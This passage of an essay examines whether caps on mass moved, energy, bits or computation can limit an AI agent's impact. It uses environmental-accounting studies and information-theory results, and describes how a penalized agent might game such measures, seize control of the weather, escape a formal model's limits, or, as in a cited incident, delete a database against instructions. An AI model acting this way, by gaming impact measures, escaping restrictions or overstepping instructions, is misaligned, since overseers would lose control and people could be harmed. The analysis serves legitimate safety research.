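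The weather gives the agent a more immediate reason to do this. Suppose it expects ten tasks, and each would disturb the air again and add 5 × 10^21 kg·m to its total penalty. If it uses the first task to build a weather-control system, that task disturbs the air no more than it would have anyway, and the agent avoids most of the other nine penalties. So a rule meant to make the agent leave the world alone could lead it to take control of the atmosphere. This couldn't happen with an agent that handles a single task and has no stake in later ones, which is a good reason to penalize each task separately.

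### Kilograms and metres that someone can measure

The coarse version counts only objects the agent deliberately moves. Freight companies already use a larger unit, the tonne-kilometre (a million kg·m). The distances and masses below are examples.

| Action | Mass and distance | Kilogram-metres |
|---|---|---|
| Release a microgram of a pathogen into a room | 10^-9 kg, 10 m | 0.00000001 |
| Swap the labels on two medicine bottles | 1 g in all, 20 cm | 0.0002 |
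| Fill the cauldron | 100 kg, 1 m | 100 |
| Post a letter to a town 500 km away | 20 g, 500 km | 10,000 |
| Level a building site with an earthmover | 1,000 tonnes, 50 m | 50,000,000 |

Ranking these cases by the mass moved nearly reverses the order in which most people would fear them. A microgram can contain about a million bacteria, but the earthmover scores 5 million billion times as much. A birthday card scores a hundred times as much as the cauldron, and the same as a letter of equal weight that ruins someone.

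No cap on this measure would forbid the pathogen and still let the robot work. A cap of 1,000 kg·m would allow ten cauldrons but forbid the birthday card, and the agent could release the pathogen 100 billion times before reaching it. A cap low enough to forbid the pathogen would stop the robot from moving at all, because moving a 10 kg arm 1 millimetre already adds 0.01 kg·m.

Kilogram-metres work better where the danger comes from bulk. Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry 40 pallets of 500 kg each over 30 metres, a total of 600,000 kg·m. If its wheel sensors and load cell show 2 million kg·m at the end of the shift, it has moved a lot of stock that nobody asked it to. The designer has to decide whether to count the whole path or only the final displacement. A pallet carried 50 metres away and back has no final displacement, but it could have hit someone on either trip.

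The total for the barge depends on how "deliberately" is interpreted. If the agent only meant to untie a 2 kg rope and put it down a metre away, the total is 2 kg·m. Including the barge raises it to 50 million kg·m, but then somebody has to judge what the agent intended or forecast what its actions will set in motion. Counting only intended movements leaves out side effects, which an impact measure is supposed to limit.

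### Weighing the economy

The closest thing to a test of such measures comes from environmental accounting, where researchers also want a simple physical quantity to stand in for harm. They have compared several such quantities with detailed estimates of the damage products cause.

The nearest equivalent to matter moved is MIPS, or material input per service unit, which Friedrich Schmidt-Bleek of Germany's Wuppertal Institute invented in about 1992. von Weizsäcker, Lovins and Lovins, in *Twenty examples revolutionising material productivity*, describe it as the tonnes that must be "moved about somewhere in the world" to provide a service. Ritthoff, Rohn and Liedtke (2002), in *Calculating MIPS*, give the formula:

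MIPS = MI / S

MI is the mass of everything that people take or shift from its place in nature. It has separate categories for minerals and fuels, plants and animals, water, air, and the soil that farming and forestry move. S is the number of times the product performs its function. The formula doesn't include distance.

In the foreword, Schmidt-Bleek says that producing a kilogram of copper takes 500 kg of material, a kilogram of aluminium 85 kg, and a kilogram of steel 5 to 25 kg. For a 2 kg copper pan that cooks 10,000 meals, the metal alone therefore takes 100 grams of material per meal, compared with at most 5 grams for a steel pan of the same weight that cooks as many meals.

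The case for MIPS closely resembles the case for limiting an AI physically. Ritthoff and colleagues point out that industry emits between several hundred thousand and a million substances, and that researchers have thoroughly studied the effects of only a few hundred. Everything that enters the economy eventually leaves it as waste or emissions, so reducing the input should also reduce harms that nobody has discovered yet. *Material Flow Analysis, TMR and the MIPS-Concept* (1999) likewise calls material flows a proxy for "the totality of the unspecific environmental risks" of human activity.

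Ritthoff and colleagues acknowledge that MIPS doesn't reflect the hazards of particular substances, so a tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of arsenic. *National Material Metrics for Industrial Ecology* adds that weight can conceal volume, toxicity and damage to land. It leaves water out of its totals because its weight would obscure everything else. The atmosphere has the same effect on the atomic measure.

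### Does weight predict damage?

*Economy-wide material flows and environmental policy* (de Bruyn, Sevenster and colleagues, 2004), a study for the Dutch environment ministry, compared how many tonnes of each of 34 materials the Netherlands used in 2000 with the damage each caused from extraction to disposal. A straight-line relationship with weight accounted for less than 3% of the variation in damage (R² = 0.0275). Sand was at one extreme, with huge tonnages and little harm, and animal fats were at the other.

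van der Voet, van Oers and Nikolic (2004), in *Dematerialization*, explain why the relationship is so weak. Damage per kilogram varies by many orders of magnitude, and it tends to be lower for bulk materials than for those that people use in small amounts. Suppose a country uses 10 million tonnes of one material that does 1 unit of damage per tonne, and 10,000 tonnes of another that does 1,000 units per tonne. The total damage is the same, though one weighs a thousand times as much. Two of these researchers also worked on the ministry's study, so the papers are not independent evidence.

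de Bruyn and colleagues do allow weight one use. If the mix of materials stays the same while the total falls, damage probably falls too, so weight can serve as an early warning within one country over a short period. The warehouse robot meets this condition as long as it keeps carrying the same kinds of goods. If it starts carrying drums of solvent instead of flour, its kilogram-metres may not change at all.

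The comparison has its own weakness, since "damage" isn't a single measured quantity. The team combined twelve kinds of harm, such as global warming, toxicity and land use, and weighted them equally to avoid deciding which mattered more. Different weights would have changed the ranking, but they are unlikely to have made such a weak relationship strong.

### Does energy do better?

Energy is a better predictor, at least for some kinds of harm. Huijbregts, Rombouts and colleagues (2006), in *Is Cumulative Fossil Energy Demand a Useful Indicator for the Environmental Performance*, studied 1,218 products and services, including 750 materials. They calculated the fossil energy that goes into each one, directly or indirectly, and compared it with eight kinds of estimated environmental harm, using logarithmic scales for both, where each step multiplies the quantity by ten.

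Energy accounted for more than 93% of the variation in global warming for everything except waste treatment. This is expected because burning fossil fuel releases carbon dioxide. The share was always below 57% for land use, and it was below 20% for the toxicity of waste treatment to humans.

Errors can still be large when the percentage is high. For products with the same energy demand, the table shows the ratio of the top to the bottom of the range that should contain 95% of them.

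| Harm | Energy production | Materials | Transport | Waste treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 3.9 | 11 | 1.4 | 2,000 |
| Acidification | 76 | 76 | 16 | 34 |
| Human toxicity | 58 | 420 | 76 | 7,600 |
| Ozone depletion | 390 | 6,900 | 190 | 3.5 |
| Land use | 11,000 | 42,000 | 300 | 120 |

Two materials that take the same energy to make can therefore differ 420-fold in toxicity without either being unusual. The errors mostly come from harms that don't involve burning fuel, such as manure on fields, heavy metals leaking from landfills, and chemicals escaping from factories. These errors can be concentrated in a few products. When Huijbregts and colleagues left out chemicals and plastics, the figure for ozone depletion fell from 6,900 to 6.7.

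Cutting energy use can increase harm when the energy powers safety equipment. A factory can lower its energy use by switching off a chimney filter, for example, but it then pollutes more. An agent with a tight energy cap would have the same incentive to turn off ventilation, cooling or alarms. An auditor could check for this by metering the safety equipment separately and treating a fall in its energy use as a warning.

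Huijbregts and colleagues recommend energy demand only for a first screening, when data for a full assessment are lacking. They note that they tested it against calculated rather than observed damage. Their calculations left out several problems that they don't expect to follow energy use closely, including indoor exposure to chemicals and the scarcity of clean drinking water.

### A dispute over 976 products

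*Resource Footprints are Good Proxies of Environmental Damage* (Steinmann, Schipper and colleagues, 2017), a later study from the same group, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Across 976 products, fossil energy, raw materials, land and water together accounted for more than 90% of the variation in estimated damage to human health and at least 90% for biodiversity. Energy was the most important predictor for health, while land and energy both mattered for biodiversity. The predictions were weaker where a manufacturing process released something harmful. For plastics, the four quantities accounted for only about 71% of the variation in damage to biodiversity.

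Heijungs (2017) used the same data in *Comment on "Resource Footprints are Good Proxies of Environmental Damage"* to argue that resource footprints are not good proxies. The predicted health damage was up to 28 times too high for some products and up to 33 times too low for others. The predictions also often ranked two similar products in the wrong order, which matters because people mostly use these assessments to choose between alternatives.

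The 90% figure is high partly because the products are so different. Health damage ranged from 2 × 10^-9 years of healthy life for a kilogram of water to 0.06 years for a kilogram of rhodium, or from about a sixteenth of a second to 22 days. Almost any measure of resource use can tell water from rhodium. The formula for R² shows how much this matters:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors / variance of the damage)

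If the damage has a standard deviation of 2 on the logarithmic scale and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a factor of about three, then R² is 1 − 0.25/4, or 94%. For a group of similar products whose damage has a standard deviation of only 0.6, errors of the same size give an R² of 1 − 0.25/0.36, or 31%.

Heijungs removed the differences in scale by adjusting the amount of each product so that its energy footprint was 1 megajoule. The average health damage was then about 9 seconds of healthy life lost, with a standard deviation of about 30 seconds. This spread is strong evidence against using energy alone to predict damage. It is weaker evidence against the method of Steinmann and colleagues, which also uses materials, land and water, because these can still differ when energy is equal.

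The most recent large test, *Analyzing the relationship between product waste footprints and environmental damage* (Laurenti, Demirer Demir and Finnveden, 2023), again used mass. It compared the waste from making 1,487 products with three kinds of estimated damage. R² was between 0.75 and 0.89, and 1% more solid waste went with 0.75% to 0.84% more damage. This is compatible with the Dutch result because the methods differed. Laurenti and colleagues used a logarithmic scale and counted waste from the whole production process, which for a metal can include hundreds of kilograms of rock, while the Dutch team used a linear scale and counted only the finished material. A product that leaves a thousand times as much waste probably does more damage, but that doesn't help much in choosing between two products with similar amounts.

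### Ordinary products and a searching agent

Companies already make the products in these studies, mostly without trying to do well on the researchers' measures, but an agent with a penalty on mass or energy would try to keep its measured total low. Arbital notes that the more an imperfect impact measure gets in an AI's way, the more reason the AI has to look for gaps in the measure's definition.

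A penalty on matter moved can lead an agent to choose a dangerous plan even if the agent isn't malicious. Suppose it has to rid a grain store of rats. Carrying in 200 half-kilogram traps over 100 metres comes to 10,000 kg·m. Carrying a kilogram of ordinary bait the same distance comes to 100 kg·m, and 5 grams of a far stronger poison comes to 0.5 kg·m. All three plans kill the rats, so the penalty favours the strongest poison. In general, it rewards plans that achieve a lot per kilogram, and substances that do that are often dangerous. De Bruyn and colleagues have the same worry about environmental policy, where a tonnage target could lead companies to replace harmless materials with lighter, more polluting ones.

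The table of errors gives a rough idea of how much a search over plans could increase toxicity. The 420-fold range for the toxicity of materials corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.67 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the toxicity of an agent's possible plans varies by that much at the same energy use, following a bell curve on that scale, and that more toxic plans do the task better. The agent would then pick the most toxic plan, which would be about 150 times as toxic as a typical one among 1,000 plans and about 1,800 times as toxic among a million. Energy use would still predict toxicity just as well across all the plans, but not for the one the agent picks.

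A high correlation between matter moved and harm across ordinary cases is good evidence that the measure works for an agent that chooses among ordinary options, such as a purchasing program with a fixed catalogue. It is weak evidence for an agent that can invent new plans. An auditor can track which materials and processes such an agent uses, as well as how much it uses. A falling total is reassuring if the mix stays the same, but if the total falls because the agent has switched to unfamiliar chemicals or processes, the measure may have stopped tracking harm.

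The Dutch team addressed this by multiplying the mass of each material by its estimated damage per kilogram. Between 1990 and 2000 the total rose by 17%, while the economy grew by 33%. A designer could weight an agent's kilogram-metres in the same way, so that a gram of poison counts for more than a tonne of sand. But the weights come from a list of harms, which a physical measure was supposed to make unnecessary, and the agent would still get no extra penalty for a harm that isn't on the list.

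## Actions that work through information

A forged prescription sent by email can kill a patient, as a few grams of poison can, but unlike the poison it has no mass worth measuring. Sending it is an information action, which works through what the message says. If such actions can do great harm, capping an agent's energy use doesn't cap the harm, however accurately the energy is measured.

### Triggers and stored energy

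The German physician Julius Robert Mayer was one of the first people to argue that the total amount of energy never changes. In 1842, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mayer, Julius Robert*, he based this argument on the principle that a cause is equal to its effect. If every cause were equal to its effect in this way, an energy cap would be an excellent safety measure, because an agent that put in 1,000 joules could never bring about more than 1,000 joules' worth of effect.

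In 1876, Mayer wrote an essay about events that don't fit the principle, such as a spark setting off a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen. He called such an event an *Auslösung*, German for a release or triggering, and observed that the size of its cause has no fixed relation to the size of its effect. A spark of about 0.00002 joules can ignite hydrogen mixed with air. Burning a gram of hydrogen releases about 120,000 joules, six billion times as much, and the same spark would ignite a kilogram. The total energy doesn't change, because the energy of the explosion was in the gas before the spark.

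The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had made the same point three years earlier, in an essay on free will that he read to a discussion club in Cambridge. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that kindles a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". In each case, he wrote, a system holds potential energy that it can't release until it reaches a certain configuration. The work needed to get it there "bears no definite proportion to the energy developed". As an inequality:

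energy released ≤ energy the agent puts in + energy already stored

A cap on an agent's energy consumption limits the energy it puts in, but not the stored energy that its actions release. If a push of 1 joule dislodges a 1-tonne boulder 100 metres above a road, the boulder can reach the road with 981,000 joules. A cap is better suited to a blunt robot arm, because almost all the energy with which the arm hits a person comes from its motor.

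Maxwell's spark ignites gas directly, but his "little word" starts a war only if people understand it and act on it. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson described this difference in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). A kicked stone moves with energy from the kick, whereas a kicked dog responds with energy from its own food. You could use a limit on the force of the kick to predict how far the stone can go, but not whether the dog will bite.

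Bateson added that a letter you don't write can get an angry reply. This is a problem for anyone who treats the null action, doing nothing, as harmless. Suppose an agent's job is to pass on gas alarms from a chemical plant. If it stays silent during a leak, it uses no energy, sends no bits and moves no matter, but workers on the night shift could die because it didn't warn them.

### The energy cost of an email

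A 2-kilobyte email is about a page of plain text, or 16,000 bits. At the Landauer limit, erasing that many bits at 300 kelvin releases

16,000 × 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 5 × 10^-17 joules

Strictly, this is the minimum energy needed to clear the email from memory so that the memory can be reused. At that minimum, the 981 joules it takes to fill one cauldron would be enough to clear more than two billion such emails for every person alive.

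Real computers use far more, and an AI model that writes the email uses more still. In August 2025, Google reported measuring 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 joules, for the median text request to its Gemini assistant. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave an average of 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT query, about 1,200 joules, without explaining how he arrived at it. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such figures on his blog, calculates that this equals five to ten seconds of streaming video.

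A request to a coding agent uses much more energy than a typical query because the agent works through many steps. In January 2026, Willison reported an estimate by Simon Couch, a heavy user of a coding agent, that a day's use equalled about 4,400 typical queries. At Altman's figure, that is 1.5 kWh (5.4 million joules), roughly one run of a dishwasher. These numbers could be far off. In February 2026, Willison complained that the major AI companies still refused to publish full figures.

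A query uses about 10^19 times the Landauer limit for the email it produces, so a power meter can detect it. But the meter would read about the same for a birthday greeting and a forged prescription of equal length. Even the oracle's cap of 100 kWh would allow about 290,000 queries, enough to write a separate fraudulent email to every adult in a large city.

### What one bit is worth

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give a way to compare what information costs with what it is worth. They start with a system's viability, meaning how well it keeps itself in an orderly state. They measure this as minus its entropy, in bits. Then they imagine scrambling the match between the system and its surroundings while leaving everything else alone. If you swap rocks between fields, they last as long as before. If you move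 birds that have hidden food into random parts of the forest, they can't find it, and more of them die. The thermodynamic multiplier is:

κ = (viability with the information − viability after scrambling) / bits of information

Acquiring one bit of information takes at least the energy set by the Landauer limit. The system could instead use that minimum energy to lower its own entropy by one bit. When κ is above 1, a bit acquired at the minimum energy therefore benefits the system more than lowering its entropy directly would.

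In their small worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. It knows which one, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It can reach food in any of the middle three places immediately, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. That takes 1.37 bits, and the rest of the information makes no difference to its survival. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits after five steps, because it sometimes starves. The multiplier is 22.1 / 2.32, or about 9.5.

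The number can be much larger. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is equally likely to be in either of two places, and there is only time to visit one. Knowing where it is increases the average energy gained by half a million joules, while the bit requires at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, a ratio of about 1.7 × 10^26. A hamburger twice as big would double the ratio, although the information would still be one bit.

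This approach registers some harms that physical entropy misses, such as mixed-up labels on two medicine bottles. If someone peels the labels off and sticks them back on at random, a nurse loses one bit of information and gives the wrong medicine half the time. This is the kind of scrambling used in the definition of the multiplier. A deliberate swap is worse because a nurse who trusts the labels is wrong every time, even though they still carry a full bit about what is in the bottles. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also allow for this case by giving information negative value when a system acts on it in the wrong way, as when a bacterium senses food and swims away from it.

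To use the multiplier as a safety measure, somebody must decide whose viability counts and over what period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and also that entropy is a weak measure of wellbeing. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so turning one into the other need not reduce viability by this measure. Their figure for the energy required is a theoretical minimum, and something other than the system may supply that energy. The analysis also ignores any energy that passes between the system and its surroundings during the scrambling.

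### A limit on how far information improves control

If each bit of information gave an agent only a fixed amount of control, a designer could limit the agent by limiting what it observes. One theorem seems to make this possible.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compare a controller that can observe a system with one that acts blind. Earplugs are blind, since they muffle sound without registering what it is. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the sound with a microphone and produce an opposite wave. Let ΔH be the drop in the system's entropy, in bits, and let I be the number of bits that the controller's action shares with the system's starting state. Then:

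ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I

ΔH_blind is the largest drop that any blind controller could achieve. Each bit of observation therefore adds at most one bit to that maximum. For example, a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip the switch or leave it. A blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty about the lamp's state. One look provides one bit, which lets the controller make sure the lamp is off. This reduces the uncertainty by one bit, the maximum under the theorem.

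A LessWrong post on the theorem, *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, gives a less tidy example, a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and the player enters a guess. If the guess matches, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible and may see some of the picked string's digits before entering a guess.

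| Digits seen | Entropy of the output | Drop from 5 bits | Most the theorem permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The first digit is worth only 0.09 bits to the player, but the last is worth 2.83. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only their total value. The early digits add so little that the last can add a lot without pushing the total past the limit.

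In the table, a blind player gains only 0.06 bits, although the theorem allows for 1. This is because ΔH_blind is a maximum over every possible starting distribution, including ones that suit a blind player unusually well, as Touchette and Lloyd explain in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). *Proof Explained*, the sequel to the LessWrong post, works out the best distribution for this game. If the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a player who always entered 11111 would get 00000 every time, lowering the entropy by one bit.

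### One bit can open any number of valves

The AI researcher John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation a single bit of observation can unlock, where each bit of optimisation halves the range of states the world could end up in. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) answers that there is no limit, because of passwords. A rule could compare the start of an action with a secret key and, if they match, copy the rest of the action into the world. Even with a short key, the rest of the action can be any length.

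Suppose a control room has 1,000 valves, each open or closed at random, and a lock whose key is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Anyone who enters the right key can set all the valves. An agent that has to guess the key succeeds half the time, so it removes 500 bits of uncertainty on average, while an agent that has seen the key removes all 1,000. One bit of observation therefore adds an average of 500 bits of control. With a million valves, it would add 500,000.

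The theorem still holds, but only because its blind maximum is taken over all possible starting distributions, including one where the key is always 0. A blind agent that always enters 0 would set all 1,000 valves in that world, so ΔH_blind is 1,000 bits and the theorem permits the informed agent 1,001. This limit is correct but not useful in a world with locks. With a key of 40 binary digits, a blind guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, so knowing the 40 bits accounts for nearly all of the 1,000-bit reduction.

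Other ways of saving the theorem achieve little. If success is measured by an expected score instead of entropy, the blind maximum is already at least as high as any informed agent's score, because it takes the best blind action in the luckiest starting state. Adding up bits over a long run also helps little. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak". That version guarantees only that some strategy stays within the limit. Other strategies may exceed it because the sum leaves out links between earlier measurements and later actions.

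dr s does find conditions on the password trick. The agent has to know how the lock works, as well as the key. In a world with reversible laws, working the lock also uses up a few bits that somebody set to known values beforehand, much as an engine uses up fuel. A commenter on *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* objected that someone with a game account's password can do a lot only because they already know the game. Written out in full, that knowledge would contain more bits than the control it brings. dr s agreed but pointed out that knowledge of regular laws compresses well, and doubted that any firm theorem was available. The thief doesn't need the game's source code.

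Another commenter argued that whoever built the switch did most of the optimisation, and the person who flips it only chooses between two outcomes. This seems right, and the optimisation built into the switch is the informational counterpart of Mayer's stored energy. But it should not reassure the people affected much, because they have already built the switches. Bank accounts, cloud databases and factory controllers are designed so that a short, authorised command can have a large effect.

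### Getting more control out of each joule

Some researchers treat leverage of this kind as a sign of ability. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence by how much a system raises the probability of outcomes that would otherwise be very rare:

lift = (probability with the system − probability without it) / probability without it

The outcomes must also be "valid", which may mean physically possible, biologically viable or correct, depending on the field. If a dam's gates open by accident on one day in 100,000 and an agent's command makes this certain today, the lift is 99,999. Lift can thus capture the effect of a command that an energy measurement would miss. But a doctor who saves a patient with a 1 in 100,000 chance of recovery has the same lift. Whether the opening of the gates counts at all also depends on who decides which outcomes are valid.

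Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, bring energy back in. They start from empowerment, a measure of how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. An agent that can choose among eight has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of it. They divide this by the expected energy cost of the actions:

empowerment per joule = largest value of (bits of control / expected joules)

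Choosing one of eight options counts as 3 bits. Pressing one of eight buttons at 0.015 joules per press therefore gives 200 bits per joule, while pushing a crate to one of eight spots at 1,000 joules per push gives 0.003 bits per joule. By this measure, pressing buttons is more than 60,000 times as efficient, and the ratio is the same whether the buttons play music or open dams.

That comparison leaves out the energy the agent uses to think, which Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting by default. If each choice takes one AI query of 1,224 joules, the buttons give about 0.0025 bits per joule and the crate 0.0013, so the buttons are less than twice as efficient. Because a software agent's physical actions use little energy compared with its queries, a cap on its total energy use would mostly limit its thinking, and a weak command would use about as much energy as a powerful one.

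Takahashi and Hayashi want a fair way to report efficiency and don't propose their measure as a safety limit. But one of their formulas defines the greatest empowerment available when expected energy must stay below a budget E₀, and a capable agent under a joule cap faces the same problem. If its training rewards it for keeping its options open, the cap gives it a reason to switch from actions whose impact an energy meter can measure, such as moving crates, to ones whose impact it can't, such as pressing buttons.

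Better hardware will also loosen a fixed energy cap. Takahashi and Hayashi put the Landauer scale at 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. In their worked example, training a larger language model instead of a smaller one gained only about 0.1 bits of text compression per joule. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest how much room there is for improvement. A cap of a million joules allows about 800 queries at Altman's figure. If queries become a hundred times more efficient, the same cap will allow about 80,000.

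### Auditing a cap of a million joules

Real incidents give a rough test of these measures. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, despite his instruction to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, and he later recovered them. In May 2000, an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" spread by sending itself to the contacts of people who opened its attachment. It reached tens of millions of computers, and estimates of the damage run to billions of dollars. In April 2013, intruders used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. US shares lost about $136 billion in value and regained it within minutes.

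The newest case is harder to classify. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026).

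The table applies a cap of a million joules to these cases and some everyday ones. It assumes that each message or command uses 1,000 joules, which is roughly what one AI query uses, or a 100-watt computer in ten seconds. The cryptocurrency row describes something intruders often do, rather than a particular incident.

| Action | Joules | Harm | Result of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the live database | 1,000 | business records lost for a time | miss |
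| Send the first self-spreading email | 1,000 | billions of dollars | miss |
| Post the false report | 1,000 | $136 billion for a few minutes | miss |
| Secretly mine cryptocurrency on ten of the owner's 500-watt servers for a day | 432 million | stolen computing and electricity | caught |
| Find the cryptographic weaknesses | not published | none reported so far | unknown |
| Send a birthday email | 1,000 | none | rightly allowed |
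| Do a day's ordinary coding | 5.4 million | none | false alarm |
| Heat 150 litres of water by 40 °C | 25 million | none | false alarm |
| Charge an electric car with 60 kWh | 216 million | none | false alarm |

The cap misses three of the four harmful actions with a known energy and forbids three of the four harmless ones. Those proportions mean little, because they depend on which examples were chosen. Raising the cap to 300 million joules would allow all four harmless actions and still forbid the mining, but it would still miss the other three harmful actions. The false report and the birthday email use the same energy, so any cap low enough to stop the report would also stop the email.

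The cryptographic search may have used a lot of energy, so a low enough energy cap might have prevented it. The same cap would also have prevented harmless mathematics of the same difficulty, and limiting the computation behind such discoveries is a separate question from limiting what an agent does with them. Once somebody has a method, an energy cap would not stop it from spreading, because a 20-page description is about 60 kilobytes and takes almost no energy to copy.

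An auditor with only the energy log would have trouble finding any of the three misses. On a day of 4,400 queries, the one that deletes a database accounts for about 0.02% of the energy, far less than the normal day-to-day variation. If the log stays flat during a serious incident, the harm came from something the meter doesn't track. To identify it, the auditor needs a record of the commands the agent sent and the permissions it had.

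### Following the energy downstream

The best reply to these objections is that large-scale physical destruction needs a source of energy. A tiny action may trigger the flooding of a valley, but the energy comes from water stored in a reservoir. Measuring all the energy released downstream of the agent's action might therefore catch the plans that matter most. Counting downstream energy brings back the boundary dilemma, but the next table assumes it can be done perfectly and sets a cap of 100 kWh of additional energy compared with the null action.

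| Message or command | Extra energy downstream | Result of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Open a dam's gates, so that a million tonnes of water falls 50 metres | 136,000 kWh | caught |
| Send the self-spreading email, if ten million 100-watt computers each run a minute longer | 17,000 kWh | caught |
| Post the false report | close to zero | miss |
| Delete the live database | close to zero | miss |
| Send a true storm warning, so that 40,000 cars each drive 50 km to safety | 1.2 million kWh | false alarm |
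| Send a false all-clear, so that the same people stay at home | less than zero | miss |

Counting downstream energy use catches the dam, which metering only the agent would have missed by a wide margin. It catches the email less reliably, because total energy use might even have fallen if companies responded by shutting down their mail servers. It misses the false report, because the stock exchange's computers were running anyway and a fall in share prices uses no energy itself. It does worst with the storm. The warning that saves people uses over a million kilowatt-hours and the lie that drowns them saves that much, so the cap forbids only the warning.

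A meter may also detect a release too late to stop it. If the dam releases 1,000 tonnes of water a second, it passes the 100 kWh mark in under a second, and a meter at the gates could raise the alarm at once. But if the gates take ten minutes to close, another 300,000 tonnes or so will get through first. There may be time to respond to a fire in a timber store, but not to an explosion. Applying the cap to fast releases therefore requires a forecast, and most of the work of forecasting is understanding what the message will lead people and machines to do.

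A more practical version limits the energy that the agent can release. The designer lists every energy store that the agent's commands can reach, such as reservoirs, furnaces, raised loads and pressurised tanks, and puts a lock that needs a human key on each of the large ones. If the remaining stores hold a total of 5,000 joules, then by the inequality for triggers, the agent can't directly release more than 5,000 joules plus whatever it puts in itself. This physical bound doesn't depend on a forecast. It fails if the agent persuades someone to turn a key or if the list omits a store, and it doesn't cover the cases of the database and the false report.

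### Counting bits instead of joules

Because messages contain so little energy, a designer might limit the number of bits an agent may send. This avoids the false alarms about heavy equipment, since switching on a water heater or a car charger takes only a short command, but it does little to reduce the misses. At 8 bits per character, a 30-character command that deletes a database has 240 bits, and the false report about the White House had about 570. The birthday email has 16,000, the self-spreading email had about 80,000, and a holiday photograph may have 24 million. A cap of 10,000 bits would stop both emails and the photograph but allow the deletion and the false report. It would also allow the command that starts the secret mining, which the joule cap caught. Using both caps together would still miss the deletion and the false report.

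An extremely tight limit on bits, unlike a limit on joules, lets people list every message an agent could send and consider beforehand what each would do. An agent that sends n bits can choose among at most 2^n messages. Ten bits allow 1,024 messages, which would take about 85 hours to review at five minutes each. Twenty bits allow just over a million, which would take about ten years without a break. The 570 bits of the false report allow far too many to review.

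A limit of ten bits suits an agent that picks from a menu, such as one that routes parcels to 1,000 destinations, but it would make most other agents useless. Whoever checks the menu has to judge what the messages mean, so the protection comes from their judgment, and the bit limit only keeps the menu short enough to check.

The limit has to cover the agent's whole period of operation, because 57 messages of ten bits each add up to the length of the false report. It also has to cover timing. An agent that can send its answer at any second within an hour has 3,600 moments to choose from, which adds nearly 12 bits and more than doubles what each message can convey. The operators can remove those bits by releasing every answer at a fixed time. They also have to include silence among the permitted messages and check it like any other.

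## Capping the computation and electricity an AI may use

An operator can limit what an AI runs on without knowing what its messages will lead people to do. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, suggests starting with severely restricted machines. Their designers should be able to prove that each machine will:

- run only on specified hardware
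- use only specified resources
- shut down reliably in specified conditions
- limit its self-improvement so that these restrictions stay in force.

*Autonomous technology and the greater human good* argues that any system that acts roughly rationally will tend to protect itself, acquire resources, copy itself and become more efficient. Confining it to specified hardware and resources stops it from acquiring more. Limiting self-improvement matters because a machine that learns to do the same work with a tenth of the energy can do ten times as much work under the same energy cap.

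Engineers would prove these properties within a formal model of the computer, so the proofs hold for the real computer only to the extent that the model is accurate. Omohundro warns that a system with a motive to break its limits will look for situations in which the model is wrong. He cites an attack on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine but should not be able to read each other's data. In the attack, one virtual machine could recover another's decryption key from traces in the processor's instruction cache.

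He therefore wants designers to prove that the system can't exceed its limits and to give it goals that don't conflict with them. Goals alone wouldn't be enough, because the system might understand "resources" differently from its makers. Even a sound proof about hardware holds only with some probability, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. A power supply that can't deliver more than 8 kilowatts is cruder than a proof, but it still works if the software has a bug. This limit doesn't help if the agent persuades someone to switch on a second machine.

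Omohundro meant the restrictions to be temporary. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he compared early systems to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until the arch is complete. These early systems would help people prove that less limited successors were safe. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that advanced AI would soon make such proofs feasible.

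### What a computing cap limits

The number of operations a machine can perform is its power multiplied by its running time and by the number of operations it performs per joule. Suppose a server has eight Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1 kilowatt and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 4 × 10^11 per joule. In a day the server uses 192 kWh and performs 2.8 × 10^20 operations.

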